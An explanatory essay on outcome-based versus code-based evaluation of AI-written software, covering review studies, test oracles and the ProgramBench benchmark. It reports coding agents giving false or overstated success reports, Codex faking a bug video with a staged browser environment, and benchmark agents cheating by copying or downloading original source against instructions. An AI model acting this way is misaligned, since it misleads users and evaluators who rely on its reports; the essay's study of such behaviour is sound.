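# Judging AI-written software by its behaviour or by its code

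## Two ways to judge a program

There are two broad ways to decide whether a program is good enough to rely on. Outcome-based evaluation judges it only by what people can observe when it runs, such as the price on the screen, an email that arrives, or a crash. Code-based evaluation judges it by its source code, the text that a programmer writes and a computer executes. A colleague may read the code (code review), or a tool may measure how tangled it is or scan it for known kinds of mistake without running it (static analysis). More rarely, someone proves mathematically that the code has a certain property. Programmers have argued about the right mix for more than fifty years. The argument matters more now that AI systems write a great deal of code, because the people who must rely on that code did not write it.

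### How a coding agent works, and why its word is not enough

Most AI-written software comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and write files, run commands and revise their work until they judge a software task done. Examples are Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the idea in *What is agentic engineering?* as running tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

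His companion guide, *How coding agents work*, describes the loop. A language model alone only continues a text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, turns those continuations into actions. The harness starts the text with instructions hidden from the user, including a list of tools and the format for requesting one, and then adds the user's request. If the model's continuation contains a tool request (open this file, replace these lines, run this command), the harness carries it out and appends the result. It then sends the whole text back, because the model keeps no memory between calls. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool request. The most important tool here is the one that executes code, because it lets an agent write a function, run it, get an error message and try again before a person has looked at anything.

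A coding agent usually ends by reporting success, often mentioning that tests passed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 bad claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. In one case, a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine that received the database commands discarded all of them. A wrong count of to-do files adds to the 37% just as a failed repair does, so the figure is not a rate of broken software. But it is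 high enough that someone other than the agent has to check the work.

Human reviewers are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Developers there submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that are reviewed before joining the shared code. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so it is not obvious that thinner review did any harm, though those measures only include faults that somebody noticed.

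Some developers don't check the program at all. "Vibe coding", in the original sense that Willison defends, means prompting a model for code and forgetting that the code exists, which may be fine for a prototype. For anything more serious, Willison (2025) argues in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* that whoever submits the code should prove it works, rather than leave that to the reviewer. Deciding what should count as proof is harder than deciding who should provide it.

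### One small program, read and run

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program that takes 10% off any order of €100 or more, then subtracts the customer's voucher. The agent writes four lines of Python.

```python
def amount_due(total, voucher):
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.90
    return total - voucher
```

A careful reviewer sees that the comparison should be "greater than or equal to", because an order of exactly €100 currently gets no discount. The reviewer may also notice that nothing stops the result from going below zero, so a €20 order with a €30 voucher leaves the shop owing the customer €10. The reviewer also sees problems that no shopper would. For instance, the threshold and the rate are bare numbers in the middle of the code, so whoever changes the promotion next year will have to search for them. All of this is code-based evaluation, since the reviewer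 has read the program without running it.

A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself and compares the result with an expected one. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on testing at Google, gives a simple example: ask a calculator to subtract 5 from 2 and check that the answer is −3. For the shop, a test might call the function with a €200 order and no voucher and check that it returns €180. That test passes, but a test with a €100 order fails because the function returns €100 instead of €90. The tester can learn that something is wrong without seeing the faulty comparison. But somebody has to think of trying €100, because a set of tests (a test suite) with only orders of €50 and €200 would pass with both faults in place.

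An end-to-end test starts the whole shop, including its web pages, server, database and payment service, and uses it as a customer would. A script opens a browser, puts a €200 lamp in the basket, pays with a test card and checks that the shop charged €180. A sequence of actions that a user takes to reach a goal, like this one, is called a user flow. The test can expose faults outside the four lines, such as a checkout page that never calls the function, or a payment service that receives the undiscounted total. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still sent its own limit of 100 with each request, so the new default had no effect.

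The two tests differ in scope, meaning how much of the program each is meant to check. Bender places integration tests between the two. These check how a few components work together, such as a server and its database. Google's rough target is 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. The most realistic tests have the smallest share because large tests are slower and more often fail for no good reason, as Graves explains in *Larger Testing*, a later chapter of the same guide. They can also span several teams' work, so it is unclear who should repair them. A failing unit test, by contrast, narrows the problem to a few lines.

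Graves also acknowledges that unit tests miss some problems. Programmers often replace a slow or awkward component with a simple stand-in during a unit test, and the stand-in may not behave like the real thing. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a plugin passed its start-up test in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in, and the agent reported that it should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Unit tests also leave out the settings with which a company deploys a program, and Graves writes that changes to such settings are the leading cause of major outages at Google. Willison notes in *Agentic manual testing* that every test can pass while the server crashes on startup or a crucial button fails to appear.

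A behavioural test supplies an input or an action and checks an externally visible result, regardless of the code inside. Both unit tests and end-to-end tests can be behavioural. A unit test that checks whether `amount_due` uses a particular internal helper is not behavioural, and it would fail if a harmless rewrite stopped using that helper.

A few more terms come up throughout the subject, and the discount function is enough to explain them:

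- An **oracle** is whatever decides whether an observed result is right. The shop owner's request serves as one for the €100 order, but it does not cover a voucher worth more than the basket.
- **Fuzzing** means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. Random totals and vouchers would soon produce a negative bill, which counts as a failure only if someone has ruled negative bills out.
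- **Coverage** is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite executes. The single €200 test executes all four lines, for full line coverage, and misses both faults.
- **Hidden tests** are tests that the author of the code, human or AI, never sees, and so cannot tailor the code to pass.

### Correct, maintainable, secure, fast

People who disagree about whether an AI-written program is "good" are often talking about different properties. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), lists nine, of which four matter most here.

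In the plain sense, a program is correct if it does what people wanted from it. The standard's closest term for this is "functional suitability", which means providing functions that meet "stated and implied needs". It uses "functional correctness" more narrowly, for the accuracy of results. Because implied needs count, the function is wrong if it lets a bill fall below zero, even though nobody told the agent to prevent that.

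arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* page summarises maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. If the shop's forty promotions were pasted into a single thousand-line function, the program might charge every customer the right amount but take a week to change. Watching it run would not show how long the change would take.

Security and speed are less clear-cut. A security hole shows in behaviour only when somebody supplies hostile input. If the shop accepts whatever voucher value a customer's browser sends, every test with an honest customer still passes. Running the program measures its speed (performance efficiency, in the standard), but a test with one order doesn't show how it will perform with ten thousand shoppers at once.

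A program can pass every test and still have messy code. Much of the disagreement over AI-written code seems to come from treating these two judgements as rivals. Evidence that behaviour is the better measure of correctness doesn't settle whether the code is maintainable. Reviewers worry about both. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% of them when an AI wrote the change, compared with 14.6% when a person did. This concern is largely about who will look after the code later, which test results can't show.

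### The limits of testing and of reading

Testing has a limit even when judging correctness alone. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that testing is a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

Dijkstra gave the argument in another lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a computer that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 per second, trying each once would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years. Any practical test would therefore cover a negligible fraction of the cases and could miss whole classes of critical ones. Faster hardware has not removed the problem. A machine that does a billion multiplications per second could try all 2^54 in about seven months, but it would need about 10^22 years for the 64-bit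 numbers now in common use.

Testing can prove a program correct if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, an exception that the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. The discount function nearly qualifies. Order totals up to €1,000 in whole cents, combined with three sizes of voucher, make about 300,000 cases, which a computer can run in moments. One would still need the right answer for each case, and the result would cover only the function, not the checkout page around it.

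Dijkstra's own solution was to examine the code. Without doing so, a tester has no grounds for thinking that an untested input will behave like a tested one, since there could be a special case at €437. The four lines contain a single comparison, at 100, so someone who reads them can infer that a few totals on either side of it stand for all the rest. This reduces the number of tests needed. Dijkstra hoped to eliminate testing altogether by having programmers develop each program together with a proof that it is correct. He also recognised that reading code informally often requires an excessive amount of reasoning, "with the sad result that bugs remain".

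It is not rare for reviewers to misread code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises earlier research in which Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. Dhanorkar and colleagues, in the same summary, found this difficulty with code from agents too, and some of their developers fell back on passing tests as evidence that the code was right. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, by Spinellis, suggests that this happens because it is hard to change a system by hand without understanding it, but a reviewer can approve a finished change without that understanding. People also tend to overrate how well they understand a mechanism, and language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. This argument rests on general psychology rather than measurements of reviewers, but experimental evidence points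 the same way. In a study by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Labelling the author as a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

Factors unrelated to the code can also sway a reader. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants rated four snippets, three of them with planted bugs. Each snippet came with a randomly assigned job title for its author and a note on whether the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but the note about AI did not.

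Practitioners draw opposite lessons from this. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of respondents said their own reasoning through the critical cases was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also gave test coverage less weight than they would for a colleague's work. These answers are self-reported, and the developers in Singh's study got this kind of reasoning wrong more often as the code grew more complex. Willison (2026) leans the other way, writing that confident verification sometimes means reviewing every line, but that "eyeballing every line of code" was never the most effective check.

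## The argument for judging behaviour instead of code

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, a programmer best known for *Clean Code*, a book on writing readable code, announced in a post that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". He wrote that he would lose their productivity if he read it. Instead, he placed constraints on the agents, including unit tests, plain-language test scenarios, code-quality metrics and mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to check whether the tests detect them. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the post and asks what it implies for software engineering.

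The case for this way of working has five premises:

1. Only a program's behaviour affects its users.
2. Many different programs can be equally correct.
3. AI writes more code than people can read.
4. Reading code was never a reliable way to find faults.
5. Code metrics, such as complexity scores, are only indirect evidence of correctness.

People draw either a weak or a strong conclusion from the five premises. The weak conclusion is that behaviour decides whether a program is correct, but code is still worth reading for other reasons, such as keeping it easy to change. The strong conclusion is that nobody needs to read the code at all. The premises support the weak conclusion fairly well. The strong one also depends on tests catching so many faults that reading the code would add little, and none of the premises establishes that.

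### What the people who stopped reading do instead

*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes how Martin's post split programmers into those who insist on reading every line and those who call reading a bad habit. But Martin's own practice was never purely outcome-based, since he used quality metrics, which are properties of the code. *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (Noqta, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't review the code for the same reason that he doesn't review the binary a compiler produces. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler translates a text whose meaning the programming language defines, whereas an agent has to guess whatever the request leaves out, such as what to do with a voucher worth more than the basket.

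In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) tests the application instead of reading its code. An agent derives tests from a written specification before any code exists, then turns them into a script that queries the application without a language model, so that no model can make up the test results. Bouchery still uses static analysis and coding rules to keep the code readable in case someone has to read it later.

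Martin's position has moved since July. On 19 August he wrote "I barely look at the code", according to Goldsmith (2026) in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, and soon afterwards he described a loop in which agents diagnose problems, fix them and audit the fixes. By mid-September he had concluded that agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated", in a post that Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments*. The change that Seemann calls walking back was to the constraints, and the quoted post does not mention a return to reading code. Dropping them makes Martin's position harder to defend, because in July he gave them as the reason for his confidence. Fowler finds the posts "frustratingly light on detail", so outsiders can't tell how well either version worked.

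*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) is an academic version of the argument, claiming that coding agents have made human review redundant. But it mostly argues for replacing human reviewers with other agents, which would still read the code. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. The paper draws on earlier evidence and has no new experiment.

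Others hold the weak version outright. In *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, choutos (2026) argues that developers should ask whether they have enough evidence that the code is correct, and that reading it is one way to get some. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), wants production code written by the company's model, Claude, to meet a higher bar than human code. Anthropic uses end-to-end tests, daily fuzzing and automated code review as guardrails, and Cherny warns that without them the code can become hard to maintain.

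### Only behaviour reaches the user

If "correct" means that a program does what people wanted, the premise about users is almost true by definition. A shopper who is correctly charged €90 loses nothing if the checkout code is ugly.

But "behaviour" here has to mean everything the program will ever do, including how it handles an unusual order next year or a forged voucher. A test shows a small part of that. Reading the code is another way to learn about the rest. For example, a reviewer can see from the comparison in the discount function that an order of exactly €100 will get no discount. So the premise that correctness is a matter of behaviour leaves open how best to check whether a program is correct.

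The premise that many programs can be equally correct has a similar limit. The shop's discount could sit in an `if` statement or in a table of promotions, and both could charge every customer the right amount, so it would be a mistake to mark one wrong for not resembling the other. This is a good reason for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, to judge a patch (a proposed change to the code) by running the project's tests. But a competent reader can also see that both versions work, so the premise is not a reason against reading the code. Being equally correct also doesn't make both versions equally welcome to the project's maintainers, a question that the evaluation organisation METR has put to maintainers.

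### More code than people can read

This premise has the strongest quantitative evidence. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

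Human review has become lighter elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level. For changes without detectable AI use, it had fallen to 46%, so reviewers seem to be commenting less on code in general.

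Because reviewers are scarce, people can't read all AI-written code. They could still read the riskiest parts, have machines read the rest, or ask for less code. The shortage doesn't show that tests find faults better than reading does.

As human review declined, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) stayed flat or fell slightly. That share should have risen if many more changes were breaking things immediately, so He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

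The revert rate can't show much more about correctness. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The shop could deny a discount on €100 orders for months without anyone noticing. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays the same. If a developer used to submit 100 changes, two of them reverts, and now submits 200, four of them reverts, the rate hasn't changed, but twice as many changes went badly enough to undo. In the study's estimates for April 2026, pull requests per developer had risen 1.8 times and reverts 1.4 times, so there were fewer reverts per change but more in total.

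Bug-fix pull requests grew even faster, by 2.6 times, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is only suggestive, because there was no data on which files changed.

Another problem with using this company as evidence for Martin's approach is that it replaced much of its human reading with machine reading. The study does not compare reading with testing, and it doesn't show what would have happened if neither people nor machines had read the code.

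### How many faults readers find

Seemann's first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he then dismissed this as a knee-jerk reaction because looking at code "was never foolproof". Experimental evidence supports this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who reviewed code from scratch found a median of 50% of the quality issues researchers had planted. Other developers started from an automated review that already reported 42% of the issues on average. They found very few more and also ended at 50%.

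Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many faults there were to find, so the evidence is patchier. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identified 224 buggy pull requests that had passed review in a sample from 77 GitHub projects. This shows that reviewers miss bugs, but not how often. Monperrus cites a paper by Czerwonka and colleagues titled *Code reviews do not find bugs*. Most of what reviewers write concerns something other than bugs. Beller and colleagues classified 75% of review findings as maintainability issues and 25% as functional issues, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025). *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of comments address security.

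Human reviewers do find some bugs, so "do not find bugs" is too strong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench partly from bugs that human reviewers had caught. They filtered out low-quality comments from the histories of popular open-source projects, sampled 8,639 of the remaining discussions, and had a language model discard those about style, naming and similar matters. This left 865 discussions, a modest one in ten, in which a reviewer had pointed out a bug that the author then fixed.

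Unreliability alone is also a poor reason to stop reading code. If reading and tests each caught half of the faults, independently of each other, together they would miss a quarter. To justify dropping reading, one would have to show that spending the same hours on tests would find more faults, or that the two methods find mostly the same faults, and none of these studies measures either.

AI models have also become much better at finding bugs by reading code. In CRBugBench, a review agent receives a pull request that introduced a known bug, with no hint that it contains one, and succeeds if the bug appears among its top five comments. The best score rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, five months later. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. It ran code in only 9.7%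 of its turns, so its score largely reflects how well it reads code. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

Readers who don't know what a program is for will miss some of its faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes functions with planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. AI review caught the bugs between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the function. The arithmetic showed that a flat-rate tax calculation was wrong. But when a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, all five reviews raised a side issue about sorting and called the code correct. A tester who didn't know the convention would probably have written the wrong expected answer too, so this is as much a problem for tests as for reading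 code.

### What code metrics measure

The premise about metrics holds up well. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran static analysis on human-written and AI-written code, and the tool for Python reported defects in 55.47% of the human samples. In code from two of the AI models, many of the reports were about classes with too few public methods or names already used elsewhere in the program. A program can break both rules and still charge every customer correctly. The shop's discount function is the opposite case, since it is short and simple but has two faults.

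Poor results for metrics don't mean that reading the code works poorly, however. According to one study in *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review*, static analysis tools address only about 16% of the issues that people find in manual review. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), a small comparison on a single project, three developers found every type of defect that the tools found, and 17 more. Proof is also based on the code, but it bears directly on correctness, provided that the specification is right.

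Metrics may be better at predicting what code will cost. In the *Fragments* column of 20 November 2026, Fowler reports an experiment on 465 pull requests by CodeScene, a company with its own score for code health. Agent review of a typical healthy pull request cost 22% to 35% less than review of a typical unhealthy one. Complicated methods and conditions were among the causes. This is a reason to care about the code even if behaviour alone determines whether it is correct.

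### Quality without review at Centaur

The strong conclusion needs an example of tests so good that reading the code adds little. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) gives one from hardware. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed Intel-compatible processors. When Luu left in 2013, it had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers, who reviewed each other's work only when someone wanted a second opinion on something tricky. About 1,000 machines ran tests constantly. Roughly 80% generated new randomised tests, and the rest repeated older ones, mostly tests that had once exposed a bug. People wrote almost no tests by hand. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, while typical software companies that rely on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many per employee.

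This is one former employee's recollection, and the factor of a thousand is a guess. Still, the account suggests that a company can achieve high quality without routine review, at least if it puts about 55% of its effort into testing, as Luu estimates Centaur did. Luu rejects the objection that chips are a special case, having since tried the method on every kind of software that sceptics named.

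A bigger problem for the comparison is that people wrote Centaur's designs. Even without a reviewer, somebody had understood each part well enough to write it. When an agent writes code that nobody reads, no person has that understanding. Luu is still comfortable shipping such code, but not by relying on the tests that language models write by default, which Luu and others consider poor. Luu warns that whatever the tests don't constrain will rapidly get worse.

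Luu also describes a case that shows the risk of judging by behaviour alone. Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to show that a particular change had caused a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, it emerged that Codex had filmed an artificial browser environment built to fake the failure.

### Knowing that it works, and answering for it

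Seemann's answer to what counts as knowing is that software engineering comes down to rapid feedback on falsifiable predictions, which are those a result could prove wrong. For example, "An order of €100 will cost €90" can be checked without reading the code. The weakness of this approach is that people can overlook a prediction, and nothing shows that its test is missing. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models, but does not claim that anyone has achieved one that works well enough. Such a process would have to be better than the human one, though not perfect.

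Even a better process would let some errors through, and a few would do serious harm. Seemann imagines a defendant who blames the model, and a judge who replies that the defendant signed off on the release. On this view, a person may release code without reading it but remains responsible for it.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds the law less clear. The essay discusses StrongDM, a security-software company whose rules forbid human review of code. If an error that no human saw causes a failure, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable. Customers have no standard for judging a product that agents wrote and other agents tested, and the seller's contract probably still has disclaimers written when people reviewed the code.

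*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that from 9 December 2026, software, including AI, will count as a product in the European Union, and whoever supplies it commercially will be liable for the damage it causes, even without being at fault. A supplier therefore cannot escape liability just by having reviewed the code carefully. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the rules cover harm to people but not lost money, so a shopper overcharged because of a faulty discount would need another remedy.

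Compensation doesn't repair the program, and the Stanford essay's most serious concern is about repair. The essay accepts that agent-written code may well be better than human code, but warns that when it does fail, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because the people responsible will have stopped reading code years earlier.

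## Where the expected answer comes from

Anyone who judges a program without reading it still has to know what it should have done. Running a program takes little effort, but working out the right amounts by hand for the discount function's 300,000 or so cases, at ten seconds each, would take one person about five months. A second program could do it faster, but it might have faults of its own. The right output is often much harder to get than the program's actual output, which software testers call the oracle problem.

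Sometimes nobody has the right answer. Chemists simulate a protein because they don't know how it will move, so they have nothing to compare the result with. But we can recognise a few failures with almost no knowledge of the right answer. A crash is wrong for nearly any program, and much of fuzzing relies on this. Looking for crashes misses other errors, though, such as a shop charging €100 for a €90 order.

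Testers can get their expected answers from people, published standards, existing programs or general rules. Each can miss faults that another would catch.

### Answers that people approve

The simplest oracle is a worked example whose answer a responsible person has approved. The shop owner might agree that a €50 order costs €50, that a €100 order costs €90, and that a €200 order with a €30 voucher costs €150. A programmer can turn each example into a test. Going through examples also reveals decisions nobody has made yet. An order of €100.05 comes to €90.045 after the discount, and the owner has to choose between €90.04 and €90.05, because running the code won't show which is right.

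In a common variant, a tool saves the program's output, such as an invoice, and a person approves the saved copy. Later versions of the program must match it. This is quick, but someone who approves forty invoices in an afternoon may well approve a wrong one. The test will then fail any version that corrects the mistake.

Examples also omit cases nobody thought of, such as a voucher worth more than the basket. Still, for a new product, examples are the only oracle that comes directly from the people who wanted the product. Other oracles mostly rely on decisions that somebody else made for another purpose.

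### Standards and their test suites

If a program is meant to follow a published standard, experts may have already approved the expected answers. A conformance suite is a set of inputs and required results for checking whether a program follows a standard. For example, a developer who asks an agent for a program that reads JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, can run an existing suite instead of inventing examples. The suite's writers never saw the agent's code, so the agent's misunderstandings can't have influenced the suite.

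A test suite covers only the requirements that its writers turned into tests. The standard can also leave some behaviour unspecified. The JSON standard advises against using the same name twice in one object but doesn't specify what a program must do with a repeated name. If an order file gives its total first as €100 and then as €200, one program may use the second value and another may reject the file. Both comply with the standard, so a test that required either result would reject correct software.

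The bigger limitation is that most of what a business wants has no standard. No committee has ruled on the shop's discount.

### An existing program

A reference program supplies an answer for every input it accepts. In differential testing, testers run it and the new program on the same inputs and look for differences. If the shop is replacing its old till software, a developer can run last year's orders through both systems and compare the prices without working any out by hand.

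But the comparison shows only whether the two programs agree. If the old till gives no discount at exactly €100, although the owner promised one, a replacement with the same fault passes and a correct one fails. Two programs can also share a fault because both use the same library, or because both programmers misread the same sentence. And if the old till never accepted vouchers, it can't be used to test how the new one handles them.

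Whether copying the old faults is bad depends on the job. A company whose accounts rely on the old till's odd rounding may want the new till to round the same way, in which case the correct answer is whatever the old program gives.

### Rules that hold for every input

A tester can also check a condition that any right answer must meet, without knowing the exact answer. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. A tester can check this on a million random files without knowing what the compressed files should look like. Other conditions compare two runs, such as "a larger voucher never raises the bill".

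Many wrong programs satisfy such rules. A "compressor" that copies files unchanged passes the round-trip test every time. A checkout that charges everyone nothing never produces a negative bill and never charges more for a larger voucher. Occasionally a rule accepts only correct output, though few business programs have one that strict. For example, a sorting program's output is correct if it is in order and contains exactly the numbers that went in.

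The rule can also be wrong. In this shop, adding an item to the basket can make the order cheaper, since €99 of goods costs €99 and €100 of goods costs €90. A tester who adopted the seemingly obvious rule that adding an item never lowers the total would reject a correct program.

It therefore makes sense to combine oracles. The checkout that charges nothing gets past both voucher rules but fails the owner's first example.

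### How ProgramBench turns a program into tests

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) shows that a reference program can serve as an oracle for both small and large software. The benchmark has agents rebuild 200 open-source command-line programs from scratch. The programs range from a 212-line network utility to the PHP interpreter, the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code.

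The agent rebuilding a program (the solver) gets the working original and its documentation, but no source code. It can run the original any number of times on any input, and write the replacement in any programming language. It has no access to the internet or the tests, and it must finish within six hours and 1,000 steps.

A different agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes those tests beforehand. It can read the original's source code, which the solver can't. The procedure has five steps:

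1. The agent explores the program, its source code, its documentation and any existing tests, and chooses inputs.
2. It runs the original on them and records what an outsider could observe, such as the printed text, the files created and the code that signals success or failure. These become the expected answers.
3. It measures which lines of the original the tests executed, and writes more tests to reach the rest.
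4. A checking tool flags tests with weak conditions, and the agent rewrites them.
5. The team discards every test that the original doesn't pass reliably, and every test that a dummy program (a trivially wrong stand-in) passes.

The feedback in steps 3 and 4 greatly increases the number of tests. An agent prompted only for a comprehensive suite wrote an average of 27.8 tests per program, and six narrower prompts raised the average to 51.7. The full procedure produced a median of 770 tests per program in the finished benchmark, and 248,853 in total. About a fifth of these came from the projects' own suites, and the agent generated the rest.

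The expected answers come from the original program, not the code being tested, so a solver's mistake can't become the expected answer. Some tests use a general rule instead of a recorded output. One test for the compression program Zstandard compresses 4,096 random bytes and confirms that the program's own integrity check accepts the result. It then changes one byte in the middle of the result and requires the check to fail. Another test has FFmpeg copy a twentieth of a second of silence without re-encoding it, and requires the copy to be byte-for-byte identical.

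### How thorough the tests are

In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests executed 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This comparison favoured the agent, because it was aiming for coverage and many of the projects had never built a serious suite of behavioural tests. Yang and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison with twelve large projects that had. The projects' own suites covered slightly more of the code there, 66.1% against 62.2%. The agent's suites covered more on six of the twelve and trailed by more than ten percentage points on four. The widest gap was on Typst, a typesetting program, where the maintainers' tests reached 85.1% of the lines and the agent's 65.7%. Overall, the agent roughly matched careful maintainers, at a cost of a few dollars per program.

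A test can execute a line without checking what the line produced. To see how often the generated tests checked too little, the team measured the dummy pass rate, the share of tests that the dummy program passes. One early test ran a program with its help option and checked only that it exited without an error, so a program that printed nothing would have passed. Another looked for an asterisk anywhere in a program's output. A third accepted either of two outputs, although the original program produces only one of them.

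Flagging and rewriting such tests cut the average dummy pass rate from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the team then deleted the remaining tests that a dummy could pass. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, though their ranking stayed the same.

However, a dummy program is easy to reject. A test that rejects it checks something, but it may still accept a nearly correct program with one subtle fault.

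### Copying the original instead of rebuilding it

A solver that has the reference program can submit it instead of writing its own. In early trials, agents occasionally submitted a thin wrapper around the original. Others identified the project from its help text and downloaded the source code. No behavioural test can catch this, because the copy behaves exactly like the original, so a benchmark that judges only outcomes still needs rules about how solvers produce their programs.

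The team sets file permissions so that a solver can run the original but not read or decompile it. Before scoring, the team deletes any copies of the original from the submission. It also wipes the project's version history, which could reveal where the code came from.

Internet access was harder to police. In one experiment, the team allowed it but told four models not to look up the source code. Nine language-model judges read each record of the work, and a majority found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most of this cheating was looking up source code. For the first three models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had read the code of outside libraries on the machine, but not the code of the program. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. The exact rates are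 therefore unreliable, and the team decided to block the internet altogether.

Even blocking the internet may not prevent reward hacking, in which agents earn credit in a way the evaluators didn't intend. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team has since described it happening with the internet blocked.

### Why a task counts only if every test passes

ProgramBench treats a task as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every hidden test. The project's website, ProgramBench (2026), argues that an average pass rate would mislead because every suite includes very easy tests, such as whether the help option works. It also argues that requiring 95% or even 99% would be too lenient. One program has nearly 15,000 tests, so it could fail almost 150 of them and still meet a 99% threshold, and a single failure can point to a severe fault. For example, a checkout that displays every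 page properly but charges each card twice might fail only one test in a hundred.

The drawback is that the score becomes very sensitive near the top. If a rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results are independent, it will pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. If the chance is 99.9%, it will pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures come in clusters, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement in a model can look like a sudden leap.

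A commenter under *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to the threshold for this reason and would prefer to see the full distribution of results. It seems best to report both. The all-tests rule is right for deciding whether the new program can replace the old one, and the average gives an idea of how much work remains. Neither shows which failures users would mind. The post's suggestion to give important tests more weight is reasonable, but someone would have to choose a weight for each of the 248,853 tests.

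Yang and colleagues describe their evaluation as a "lower bound" on correctness, meaning that a faithful copy must at least pass the tests. If every test is fair, a program that fails one differs from the original, but a program that passes them all may still differ on an untested input. The true success rate can therefore be lower than the score but not higher. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy that takes an hour to do a one-second job could count as solved if the test allows enough time.

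### From no solved tasks to 38

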